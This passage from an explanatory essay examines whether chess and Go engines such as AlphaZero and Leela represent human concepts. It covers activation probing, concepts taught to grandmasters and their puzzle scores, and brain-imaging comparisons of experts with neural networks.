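where p(m) is the probability of a move m, and c is the value of the concept. If Leela gives 80 per cent to a move that makes its king safer by 20 centipawns and 20 per cent to a sacrifice that makes it less safe by 50, the preference is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = +6. The shift that recovered many of Leela's forgotten puzzles was in a direction that changes this preference, in that case for the opponent's threats. Putting less weight on its own king's safety also helped Leela solve puzzles, as did putting more weight on its own attack, while shifts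 in random directions helped much less.

The experiment shows that shifting Leela's activations along certain directions can make it play more or less safely. It doesn't fully show that Leela uses a concept of king safety, because the researchers chose each direction by its effect on the moves. A better test would take the direction from a probe for king safety and check whether shifting the activations along it has the same effect.

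In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) examined how an AlphaZero-style program, trained by another researcher, played Hex to test whether it used the concepts it represented. In Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of the board. One concept was the bridge, a pair of stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other and keep the stones connected. The researchers used probes to detect the bridge and other concepts in the network. They also built boards on which the program would win only if it used a given concept correctly. By the end of training, it could do so for every concept that helps a player connect.

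The program began passing these tests before the probes began finding the concepts in its network. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the tree search found the concepts first and the network learned them later. But the program could solve every one of these boards by blocking an opponent who was about to win, so it might have passed without distinguishing the concepts. The researchers also didn't check whether the program failed on the boards where its network hadn't encoded the concept.

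### Whose concepts are they?

The labels used to probe AlphaZero came largely from the chess engine Stockfish. Its king safety score is a programmer's formula, designed for use in a search. A grandmaster may consider a king safe because the attacker's best bishop is gone, even if the formula scores it as unsafe. McGrath and colleagues didn't ask any players to rate king safety, so their probes compare AlphaZero with a simplified version of human knowledge. Researchers could compare it with grandmasters by having several grandmasters rate the same positions, then testing whether a probe predicts those ratings better than Stockfish's formula does.

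Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) came closer to this in a study of Go, *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, by taking their labels from people. They used 9,524 games with comments by volunteer reviewers, who ranged from amateurs to professionals, and fitted probes to predict which Go terms a reviewer had used about a position. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a position whose comment contained the term above one whose comment didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a network trained mainly by self-play, the score was 0.91 for "pincer", an attack on a stone approaching the corner, 0.86 for "ko", a repeating capture, and 0.58 for "force", a word with many ordinary uses. Go terms were easier to predict than ordinary words chosen for comparison.

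These labels reflect what people notice, but they are noisy. Reviewers often leave out what is obvious to both players, and they mention things that could have happened but didn't. The average score for Go terms was about 0.7, compared with 0.98 for patterns a program had identified on the board.

Lin and colleagues chose labels for BT4's features only after extracting them, and used simple rules to check those labels. Three chess players also judged how consistent the features were. Two had ratings above 2000 and one above 1000, so all three were well below grandmaster level.

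The list of concepts is also incomplete. Even for the total score, the probe leaves part of the variance unexplained, and the plateau after the tenth block suggests that half the network computes something the probes don't capture. McGrath and colleagues looked for further concepts by breaking the activations down into recurring patterns without labels. Some patterns marked the opponent's threats or good candidate moves, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. Kramnik told Doggers that some patterns that make little sense to people seem meaningful to AlphaZero, and thought that people might be missing something important. Later researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero as directions in its activations and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

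AlphaZero could have a human concept even if the match is imperfect. Two grandmasters would also disagree about how unsafe a king is, and neither would match Stockfish's formula exactly. But because the match is imperfect, the probing results show that AlphaZero contains human concepts without showing that its knowledge consists mainly of them.

### What the game itself requires

AlphaZero may have these concepts because it is hard to play chess well without them. Material predicts the winner well, and checkmate ends the game, so any strong player has to keep track of material and king safety. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connects the findings to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that very different learners will arrive at the same concepts because the world they learn about favours those concepts.

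The Go study offers some support. Tomlin and colleagues tested two networks, one trained by self-play and one trained to imitate moves. Across words, the two networks' probe scores had a correlation of 0.97. If imitation and self-play produce such similar results, the game probably matters more than the training method. But some of the agreement could come from the labels. "Force" is hard to predict from any network because reviewers use it loosely, and a simple corner pattern is easy to predict from almost any description of the board.

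The order of learning could have the same cause. Counting pieces is easy and useful from the start, whereas subtle judgements about king safety do little to help a player who keeps losing pieces. A child and a network could both learn about material first even if they learn in different ways.

If chess does require these concepts, AlphaZero still resembles human players in keeping track of some of the same things, which is why a grandmaster can describe its games in familiar terms. But the resemblance would be much weaker evidence that AlphaZero thinks like a grandmaster, because the demands of the game could lead both to the same concepts even if they think differently. Stockfish 8, for example, has a concept of king safety written into its code and certainly uses it to choose moves, but unlike a grandmaster, it chooses them by searching millions of positions.

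Situations where the game doesn't force players to make the same choice would give better evidence of human-like thinking. In Hex, a dead cell can't affect the result, whoever fills it. People learn not to waste moves there. The program that Lovering and colleagues studied still filled such cells in 25 per cent of their tests at the end of its training, possibly because a wasted move does no harm once the result is settled.

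## Teaching grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero

The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could find only concepts that someone had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. If grandmasters can learn such a concept from a few examples, people and networks can come to share a representation even where they start with different ones. A revised version appeared in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

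### From a line of play to a direction

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a list with one weight per activation, as in a linear probe. Fitting a probe requires labeled positions, which nobody can provide for a concept that hasn't been named, so the researchers used AlphaZero's search instead.

After a search, AlphaZero has one preferred line of play and many rejected ones, which received fewer visits or lower values. The researchers recorded the network's activations at each position along the preferred line and along a rejected line. They then looked for the direction v that solves this problem:

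minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, T is the length of the lines, and v · z is the sum of the activations weighted by v. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. As in the earlier AlphaZero probes, keeping this sum small limits the direction v to relatively few activations.

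Suppose a layer has only three activations. Along the preferred line they are (4, 1, 2) and then (3, 5, 1), and along the rejected line they are (2, 3, 2) and then (1, 2, 1). The first activation is higher in the preferred line at both steps, the second at only one step, and the third at neither. The smallest weights that separate the lines by at least 1 at both steps are (0.5, 0, 0). The minimum gap matters because the condition above, taken literally, also allows a direction of all zeros.

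Some good plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the researchers reversed the inequality, requiring the concept to score lower along the preferred line. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off from it one or more moves later, which makes it harder for an accidental direction to meet all the conditions.

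One of the AlphaZero layers studied has 16,384 activations, and a few lines of play supply far fewer comparisons than that, so some direction in the activations will still nearly always fit the comparisons by chance. Finding one is therefore little evidence that it represents an idea about chess.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also tested whether such directions affect play. When they strengthened a concept's direction in the activations, the network's moves changed. This is better evidence than a probe can give that the network uses the direction. But a large enough change along any direction can alter a network's output, so the test needs a comparison with random directions, as Sandmann and colleagues did with Leela. Even an effect specific to one direction wouldn't show that the direction represents a single idea.

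### Filtering the candidates

The researchers wanted concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, since these were more likely to be unfamiliar to people. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They kept positions in which the two policies preferred different moves.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network and did the same with positions from grandmasters' games. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce them. If a layer had three activations and the third always equalled the sum of the other two, its rank would be 2.

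| Source of positions | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 23 (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 6,771 |

Representing positions from AlphaZero's games at layer 19 takes 412 more directions than representing positions from human games, about 5 per cent more, although the two sets of inputs have almost the same rank. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. Another possible explanation is that the network distinguishes positions from AlphaZero's games more finely because it trained on such games. Some of the extra directions may also have no value in chess.

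The next step tested whether a concept was teachable, first to a network:

1. The researchers found other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes.
2. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. It was the latest version whose top move matched that of the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
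3. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to reproduce the finished network's move probabilities.
4. They tested it on prototypes it hadn't seen.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For the concepts Schut and colleagues present, students improved far more with prototypes than with random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they agreed with the finished network as often as versions that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. The students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may be good training material in general, and the concept itself may account for only part of the gain.

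A final filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

Each error is the squared distance between the concept and the closest direction Schut and colleagues could build from the main directions. If the errors are 0.30 and 0.22, the novelty score is their difference, 0.08. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive no matter how many main directions they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 initial candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

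A concept could pass the filter with errors of 0.221 and 0.220, so passing doesn't mean that human games lack the concept. Games are also an incomplete record of what players know, because a grandmaster may consider an idea and decide against it. The players' reactions are arguably better evidence of novelty. They described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" and "not natural".

### Four grandmasters and 103 puzzles

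*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the published scores are anonymous. All four were far stronger than the participants in most studies of chess thinking. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's style because he had analysed its games for the earlier study of its concepts.

Each grandmaster worked at home on a different selection of three or four concepts. They had two hours for a first set of puzzles, four per concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally had two hours for a new set on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. They marked an answer correct only if the move matched AlphaZero's and the reasoning behind it was right.

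| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| Total (derived) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The counts for each player come from the PNAS version, and the totals are their sums. The preprint gave only percentages, including 44 per cent for the fourth grandmaster's final score, which fits 7 of 16. The PNAS version gives that score as 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 points for this player, so one of these figures must be wrong. If this player had 16 puzzles, the final total would be 24 of 52, or 46 per cent.

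Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small for these results. The average implies a total gain of 11 puzzles, so the eight rises must add up to at least 13 to offset the two falls. Even if the rises are spread as evenly as possible, the standard error is about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven that the published figures imply.

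Luck could also have affected the results for single concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two sets at random, so neither set should be easier on average, but each had only four puzzles. Suppose a grandmaster can solve two of a concept's eight puzzles from the start and learns nothing. There is a 21 per cent chance (15 in 70) that both are in the final set, in which case the score rises from zero to two out of four. The five concepts without a gain may still have been learnable. Schut and colleagues mention harder puzzles, overthinking and concepts that are difficult to teach as possible reasons for poor results.

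If the lesson had made no difference, the grandmasters would have solved the same 37 puzzles whichever set they were in. A random division would put 24 or more of those puzzles in the final set only about 2 per cent of the time. The grandmasters therefore probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but the study gives much less evidence about why.

### What the lesson may have taught

The study had no control group. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster knows that the natural move is often wrong in these puzzles and can look for a stranger one, which would raise the score without any understanding of a particular concept. The PNAS version acknowledges this possibility, but argues that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas and so are less influenced by such hints. That may be true, but before the lesson they had no examples of the kind of non-obvious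 idea that these puzzles rewarded.

Schut and colleagues made the necessary comparison only for their student networks, some of which they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. An equivalent test for humans would show some grandmasters solutions for unrelated concepts, then give everyone the same final set of puzzles. Few players are this strong, but four would be enough for a smaller version that also tests each player on a concept they haven't studied. If their scores rose just as much on that concept, they would have learned something general about AlphaZero's play.

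A simpler experiment shows how useful a control group can be. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people choose ten moves through a network in which each link won or lost them points. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. Participants formed groups of five "generations", each learning from the one before. In the all-human groups, one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. Another 15 groups each started with three machine players that had found the strategy through training. In all 15, someone in the next generation learned it, and in nine it survived to the last generation.

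Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so practice alone can't explain the difference. Many participants could also describe the strategy in words. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn from a machine a strategy they would rarely find themselves, but this strategy was a single rule, much simpler than a plan in chess.

The grandmasters' puzzles also had no near misses, positions where a concept seems to apply but AlphaZero's kind of move would be a mistake. A player who has learned only to prefer unusual moves would do well on the puzzles and badly on near misses. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, used near misses to test explanations of engine moves. They asked language models to write each explanation as a small program that returns yes or no for a position. One program checked whether Black had a pawn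 on d6. It separated the good example positions from the bad ones, but it also returned yes for a similar position where the advantage was gone.

Press and Golubev measured an explanation's accuracy on new good positions, new bad positions and near misses, and used the lowest of the three as its score. When they simply asked eight models for explanations, the average scores ranged from 3 to 17 per cent. Explanations that fit a few examples often fail on others. A grandmaster will usually form better explanations than these models did, but has only four examples of each concept.

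Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer is also a problem because a different move may be almost as good, or better for a person who can't find AlphaZero's later moves. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 club players that compares advice assuming perfect play afterwards with advice that allows for the moves people are likely to play next. Schut and colleagues measured the grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero, not whether their results against other people improved.

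Other researchers can't easily settle these doubts by repeating the work because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method of comparing preferred and rejected lines, and its code is public. The PNAS version says the grandmaster study "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and calls for a larger one.

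### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle from the first set, the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which brings out a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero chose 9.Bg5. If Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black is to move in either case, so the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

That difference matters a few moves later. Suppose Black castles after the bishop's retreat. White exchanges knights on d4 and captures a pawn there with the queen (12.Qxd4). Black's knight then moves to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White takes the knight with a pawn (13.hxg4), Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. According to Schut and colleagues, White is still better because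 the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were on h7.

Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues consider the combination new, because White gives up the queen for a long-term advantage and continues to bring out pieces. The bishop move, 9.Bg5, also has a more ordinary justification. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* notes that Black would like to advance the f-pawn to f5, which is less effective once Black has a pawn on h6. A grandmaster could therefore play 9.Bg5 for familiar reasons, without seeing the queen sacrifice.

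In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet queen move 21.Qd2. The move partly prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4, even though White's king stands behind that pawn on b1. The grandmaster missed this move too, but could explain afterwards how it restrained a black knight, protected a pawn and prepared the advance to b4. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four puzzles to two out of four.

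Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. In both, White improves the placement of a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice, but that describes many plans in chess. They compared the concept's direction with directions for known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, which are also very broad. The direction may represent one idea that people have no word for, or several ideas that happen to fit the same inequalities, and two correct answers out of four aren't enough to tell which.

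### Different priorities or weaker calculation?

Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. In another of their examples, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king on f8, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Human players have learned to associate an exposed king with attack, while AlphaZero formed its associations from its own games. It gives less weight to material than they do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

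The PNAS version keeps this explanation and treats it as speculation. It also mentions that AlphaZero trained to find the best move, whereas people may try to exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy as well.

The suggestion about relevance fits Gobet and Simon's account of expert thinking, in which familiar patterns bring a few moves to mind and the player calculates only those. If no pattern brings 9.Bg5 to mind, the grandmaster may never examine it. Studying AlphaZero's solutions could then help the grandmaster think of a new kind of move.

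*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* proposes a simpler explanation, that the grandmasters knew the ideas but calculated less well than AlphaZero. A player may think of provoking the pawn to h6, miss the reply 13.hxg4 four moves later and decide that the bishop move gains nothing. Weighing several known ideas against one another can also be harder than finding them. The solutions came from searches of up to 10,000 simulations, so the grandmasters were competing with AlphaZero's network and search combined, not with a single pass through the network. The grandmasters weren't relying on intuition alone either, since they had two hours for twelve puzzles, an average of ten minutes each.

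Better calculation probably can't explain the gain after the lesson, because an hour of study is unlikely to make a world-class player calculate much better. But limits in calculation could explain many of the moves the players missed before and after it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask grandmasters who hadn't chosen 9.Bg5 to evaluate it. Those who then found the queen sacrifice would probably have overlooked 9.Bg5 at first, while those who examined the line and still preferred 9.Be3 would more likely have misjudged it.

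## Brain activity and network activity compared

Brain scans can provide evidence about expert thinking that puzzle scores and spoken explanations don't. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, while a person looks at a board. This gives researchers a list of numbers for each board, much like a network's activations. But the two lists have different lengths, and no voxel corresponds to a particular activation, so researchers can't compare them number by number.

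### Three boards

Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing how the boards relate to one another within each system. Two systems count as alike if boards that produce similar activity in one also produce similar activity in the other.

Suppose board A is a Greek gift position in which the sacrifice wins. Board B is the same except for one piece, which makes the sacrifice fail. Board C looks quite different but also has a winning attack. For each pair of boards, researchers calculate how far apart a system's two lists of numbers are. The distances in this table are invented:

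| Pair of boards | Expert's brain | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (look alike) | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| A and C (both win) | 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 |
| B and C (neither) | 0.8 | 7 | 0.8 |

The expert's distances have a correlation of 0.98 with those of Network 1, although the units differ. In both sets, the two winning boards are close together. The expert's distances have a correlation of −0.70 with those of Network 2, which groups boards by appearance. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but 40 boards give 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.

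Researchers can also compute a column of distances from a simple rule, such as 0 if both boards contain a forced checkmate or neither does, and 1 otherwise. They can then test, without using a network, whether activity in a brain region differs between boards with a forced checkmate and boards without one.

### From pixels to strategy

A group at KU Leuven in Belgium has studied both people and networks using the same kind of boards. In *The Effects of Learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players* (2024), Costantino, Gunay and colleagues scanned 20 experts and 13 novices as they viewed 40 boards and judged whether each was more or less advantageous than the one before.

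For comparison, they joined two separately trained networks. The first, a version of the image-recognition network AlexNet, learned to turn a picture of a board into a description of where the pieces stand. The second, an AlphaZero-type network, learned from labelled examples instead of self-play. The researchers ran 5,000 board images through the combined network, calculated the distances in each layer and tested which properties of the boards accounted for them. Visual details mattered most in the early layers, and Stockfish's evaluation mattered increasingly in the later ones.

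Costantino and colleagues analyzed the brain data by decoding, which resembles probing a network. They trained a classifier to identify a property of the board from the voxels in one region. In experts, regions at the back of the brain mainly contained visual information, and regions further forward contained strategic information. Information about the type of checkmate appeared in areas that combine both kinds. The researchers see a parallel with the network's progression from visual to strategic information.

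The network's progression was almost inevitable, because its first half learned only to locate pieces and its second half learned to judge positions. The last layers in the comparison belong to the value output, which evaluates positions. A similar order appears in networks that have never learned chess. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes how the early layers of object-recognition networks predict activity in early visual areas of the brain, while the top layers predict activity in later ones. Any system that starts with a picture has to find the pieces before it can judge the position, whether it then recognises a pattern or searches through continuations.

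The comparison was also indirect. The network results came from distances between 5,000 boards, the brain results came from decoding 40 boards, and the paper reports no correlation between brain distances and network distances. Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025) reported on 20 experts and 20 novices in a conference abstract with the same title. They call the similarity between people and networks "striking" but don't quantify it.

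### Agreement by chance

The 2024 study also compared the participants' mistakes with the networks'. The participants did an online task with the 40 boards, and the researchers gave the same boards to Leela and the AlphaZero-type network. Leela had been right on nearly all of the 5,000 boards, and the other network on 58 per cent. The error patterns of the two expert groups, which the researchers had separated by rating and accuracy, were closer to Leela's, while the novices' were closer to the weaker network's.

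Some of this agreement would occur even if people and networks had nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the share of cases in which two unrelated decision makers would both be right or both be wrong:

expected agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

where p and q are their shares of correct answers. An expert who is right on 90 per cent of the boards would agree by chance with a network that is right on 97.5 per cent in 88 per cent of cases. With a network that is right on 58 per cent, the expert would agree in only 56 per cent.

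The formula implies that anyone who is right more than half the time will agree more, by chance, with the more accurate network, and anyone who is right less than half the time will agree more with the less accurate one. The experts' accuracy ranged from about 60 to 100 per cent, so they should be closer to Leela even if they shared none of its errors. Chance could also explain the novices' result if they were right on fewer than half the boards, but Costantino and colleagues don't report the novices' accuracy. If they were right on more than half, their closeness to the weaker network would be a sign of shared mistakes.

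Geirhos and colleagues correct for chance with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure works poorly when one side is almost perfect, because the result can then depend on a single board. Suppose a network misses one of the 40 boards and a player misses four. If the network's miss is among the player's four, they agree on 37 boards and kappa is 0.38. If it isn't, they agree on 35 and kappa is −0.04.

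Geirhos and colleagues recommend comparing people and networks on tasks where neither is close to perfect or merely guessing. When they tested image-recognition networks on line drawings and other altered pictures, the networks tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, but their errors matched people's only slightly more often than expected by chance.

Costantino and colleagues suggest that networks may need long training without labelled examples to behave like experts. But Leela differed from the other network in accuracy as well as training. To separate the effects of training and accuracy, the researchers would need to compare a self-play network with an equally accurate supervised one.

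### What experts' brains distinguish

Costantino, Bilalic and Op de Beeck (2025), in *Lower-Dimensional, Optimized Representations of High-Level Information in Chess Experts*, studied only people. They scanned 20 experts and 20 novices. The novices knew the rules and could recognise checkmate but had no formal training or rating. The 40 boards formed pairs. One board in each pair contained a checkmate, and the other differed by a single pawn, which was moved, added or removed to prevent the checkmate. There were five types of checkmate, including queen and rook, and knight and bishop.

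In the longer version of the study, according to Lichess' *Science of Chess*, each board appeared for 2.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button if they thought it was better for White than the previous one. The experts' choices clearly separated the checkmates from the other boards, while the novices' choices had no obvious order.

The researchers compared how differently each brain region responded to the boards with three rules, based on visual similarity, type of checkmate and whether there was a checkmate at all. Experts' and novices' responses matched the visual rule about equally well. Experts' responses matched the other two rules better in several visual and parietal areas and in frontal areas associated with working memory and planning movements. Appearance alone can't explain why experts' brains distinguished the checkmates, because the paired boards look almost the same.

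The result doesn't show how the experts found the checkmates, since they could tell the boards apart either by recognising a pattern or by calculating a short line. Some of the difference may come from pressing the button, which experts probably did more often for checkmates and which could affect brain areas involved in movement. The analysis Costantino and colleagues describe corrects for head movements but not button presses.

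They also measured how many dimensions the brain activity occupied, using the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. If four directions each account for a quarter of the variation, the ratio is 4. If one accounts for 97 per cent and the other three for 1 per cent each, the ratio is about 1.06. With 40 boards, the maximum ratio is 39.

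The ratio was lower in experts in most regions. Costantino and colleagues interpret this as more compact coding, which they say fits the theory of chunks and templates. There are simpler explanations, though. A strong response to the difference between checkmate and no checkmate would concentrate the variation in one direction, so this finding may partly repeat the previous one. Novices who weren't sure what to look for may also have responded less consistently, adding random variation, which spreads over many directions.

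*Low-Dimensional and Optimised Representations of High-Level Information in the Expert Brain* (Costantino, Platonov and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study. It adds that, in experts, information shifts from sensory areas towards frontal and parietal networks that serve many kinds of task. Its main conclusions all concern the human brain, so the evidence that chess-playing networks resemble it still comes mainly from the 2024 study.

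None of this is evidence about grandmasters. The experts in the 2025 study were rated 1800 or more, in some cases from online play, and the players in the 2024 study were rated from about 1750 to 2270. Players generally need to reach 2500 to become grandmasters, and by the Elo formula a player rated 2270 would score about 21 per cent of the points against one rated 2500.

### Eighteen other studies

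Brain researchers use the word "expert" loosely. *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (Williams, Palace and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 imaging studies published between 2014 and 2024. The experts' average rating, where reported, ranges from about 1500 to 2410 across the studies.

Several findings fit the idea that experts perceive positions differently. In a 2016 study by Merim Bilalić, 28 players rated above 2000 and 32 novices looked at chess positions. In the experts, a region best known for responding to faces was more active and its activity distinguished better between positions. Other studies found stronger connections between visual areas and areas involved in attention or planning actions. Some also found less grey matter in experts' brains, which Williams and colleagues suggest may reflect greater efficiency. This explanation is speculative, because most of the studies compared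 different people at a single time, which can't show whether chess changed their brains.

In one study in the review, researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of fourteen players, with an average rating of 1921, during a one-minute game and a game with 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. The front of the brain was more active in the slower game. This could reflect calculation, but players also see different positions and make fewer hand movements in a slow game.

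At least three of the 18 studies are not independent of each other, because they reused brain scans of 29 professionals that Li, Jiang and colleagues (2015) published in *A multimodal MRI dataset of professional chess players*. One of these studies, *Surface-Based Cortical Measures in Multimodal Association Brain Regions Predict Chess Expertise*, lists six grandmasters and 11 masters among the professionals. But the professionals played Chinese chess, a related game with a different board and pieces. During the scans of brain activity, they looked at a cross and tried not to think of anything in particular.

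In *Large-Scale Brain Networks in Board Game Experts* (2012), Duan, Liao and colleagues gave 15 grandmasters and masters of Chinese chess nine problems to solve in a brain scanner, allowing 20 seconds for each. The players reported solving 7.8 on average, compared with 2.3 for novices. Brain networks for attention, working memory and decisions were about equally active in both groups. The main difference was in the default mode network, a set of regions that are usually more active at rest. Activity there fell further in the stronger players than in the novices.

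Duan and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wan and colleagues that comes closer to testing intuition. When experts in shogi, or Japanese chess, had to find the best next move quickly, they activated a circuit that less expert players did not, between the precuneus, a parietal area, and the caudate nucleus, deep in the brain. The experiment shows where some of the activity occurs, but not whether the brain represents positions as a network does.

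### A more direct comparison

A better experiment would measure grandmasters and networks on the same boards:

1. Scan grandmasters, club players and beginners while they choose moves, with a few seconds per board in one session and a minute in another.
2. Run the same boards through Leela's policy network and Maia-3, and also through a Leela network with random weights and a vision network that has never learned chess.
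3. Correlate the distances between boards in each brain region with those in each network layer.
4. Check how much of the correlation remains after accounting for appearance, material, checkmate and Stockfish's evaluation.
5. Measure how well one grandmaster's distances predict another's, as a guide to the highest score a network could reach.

Suppose grandmasters' distances have a correlation of 0.30 with one another's and 0.25 with Leela's. If the simple properties in step 4 give a correlation of 0.24 by themselves, Leela adds almost nothing. If they give only 0.10, Leela and the grandmasters probably share something that those properties don't capture.

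The choice of boards matters as much as the number. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed that two systems can process inputs very differently and still represent the same items as similar. In one simulation, the two systems agreed closely on a set of birds and bicycles but not on a set of dogs and aeroplanes. The same could happen in chess. If every exposed king in the test can be checkmated, a player who calculates the checkmate and a network that detects only exposed kings will group the boards the same way. Adding boards where an exposed king is safe would distinguish the player from the network.

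Grandmasters are hard to recruit, so the analysis would also have to allow for a small sample. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides methods for testing whether a result should hold for people and boards outside the experiment.

Even a high correlation would be evidence only of similar representations. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and changed how the units in some of them were organised. The networks differed in which parts of the image affected their answers and in how well they handled unfamiliar images, but their similarity scores stayed the same.

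To learn more, researchers would need to follow brain activity as a player thinks. fMRI is too slow to separate the first glance from the calculation that follows, but magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, can track changes within milliseconds. Williams and colleagues found no chess study that had used it. If Gobet and Simon are right that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine, a grandmaster's brain activity while calculating the Greek gift should begin to resemble the network's response to the position after 2.Ng5+, even though the board on the screen stays the same.

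## Unfamiliar positions as a test of players and networks

If a player's skill rests on stored patterns, it should drop in positions that lack them, and the size and duration of the drop give a clue to what the player had stored. Someone who has mainly memorised openings should recover once the opening is over. Someone who relies on typical arrangements of pieces should struggle as long as the pieces are in unusual places, while someone who relies on general principles should lose little.

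Placing the pieces at random breaks up nearly every pattern. Chess960 is milder because it shuffles only the back rank, with Black's pieces mirroring White's, and keeps each side's bishops on opposite colours and its king between the rooks. Chassy and Gobet estimate that masters have memorised 100,000 opening moves, which become nearly useless in Chess960. But the pawns start on their usual squares, and castling takes the king and rook to the same squares as in ordinary chess, so familiar formations can return later in the game.

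### Experts on scrambled boards

Dreyfus held that experts see a position as a whole, while Simon held that they recognise its parts. *Memory for the Meaningless*, a meta-analysis of expert memory in chess and other fields, explains why scrambled material can help decide between such theories. A random board has no meaningful whole, so experts who rely on seeing the whole should remember random boards no better than novices do. Experts who store small chunks should still do slightly better, as Gobet and Simon's theory predicts. The analysis found a moderate correlation between skill and memory for random material, and the effect appeared in nearly every study. Small chunks therefore seem to explain part of experts' memory, though experts may also use larger structures.

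Chess players' remaining advantage in recalling random positions is small. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, rated players recalled an average of 2.74 chunks from game positions but 1.30 from random ones. People who didn't play chess recalled about one chunk from either type, and the difference between the groups on random positions wasn't statistically significant.

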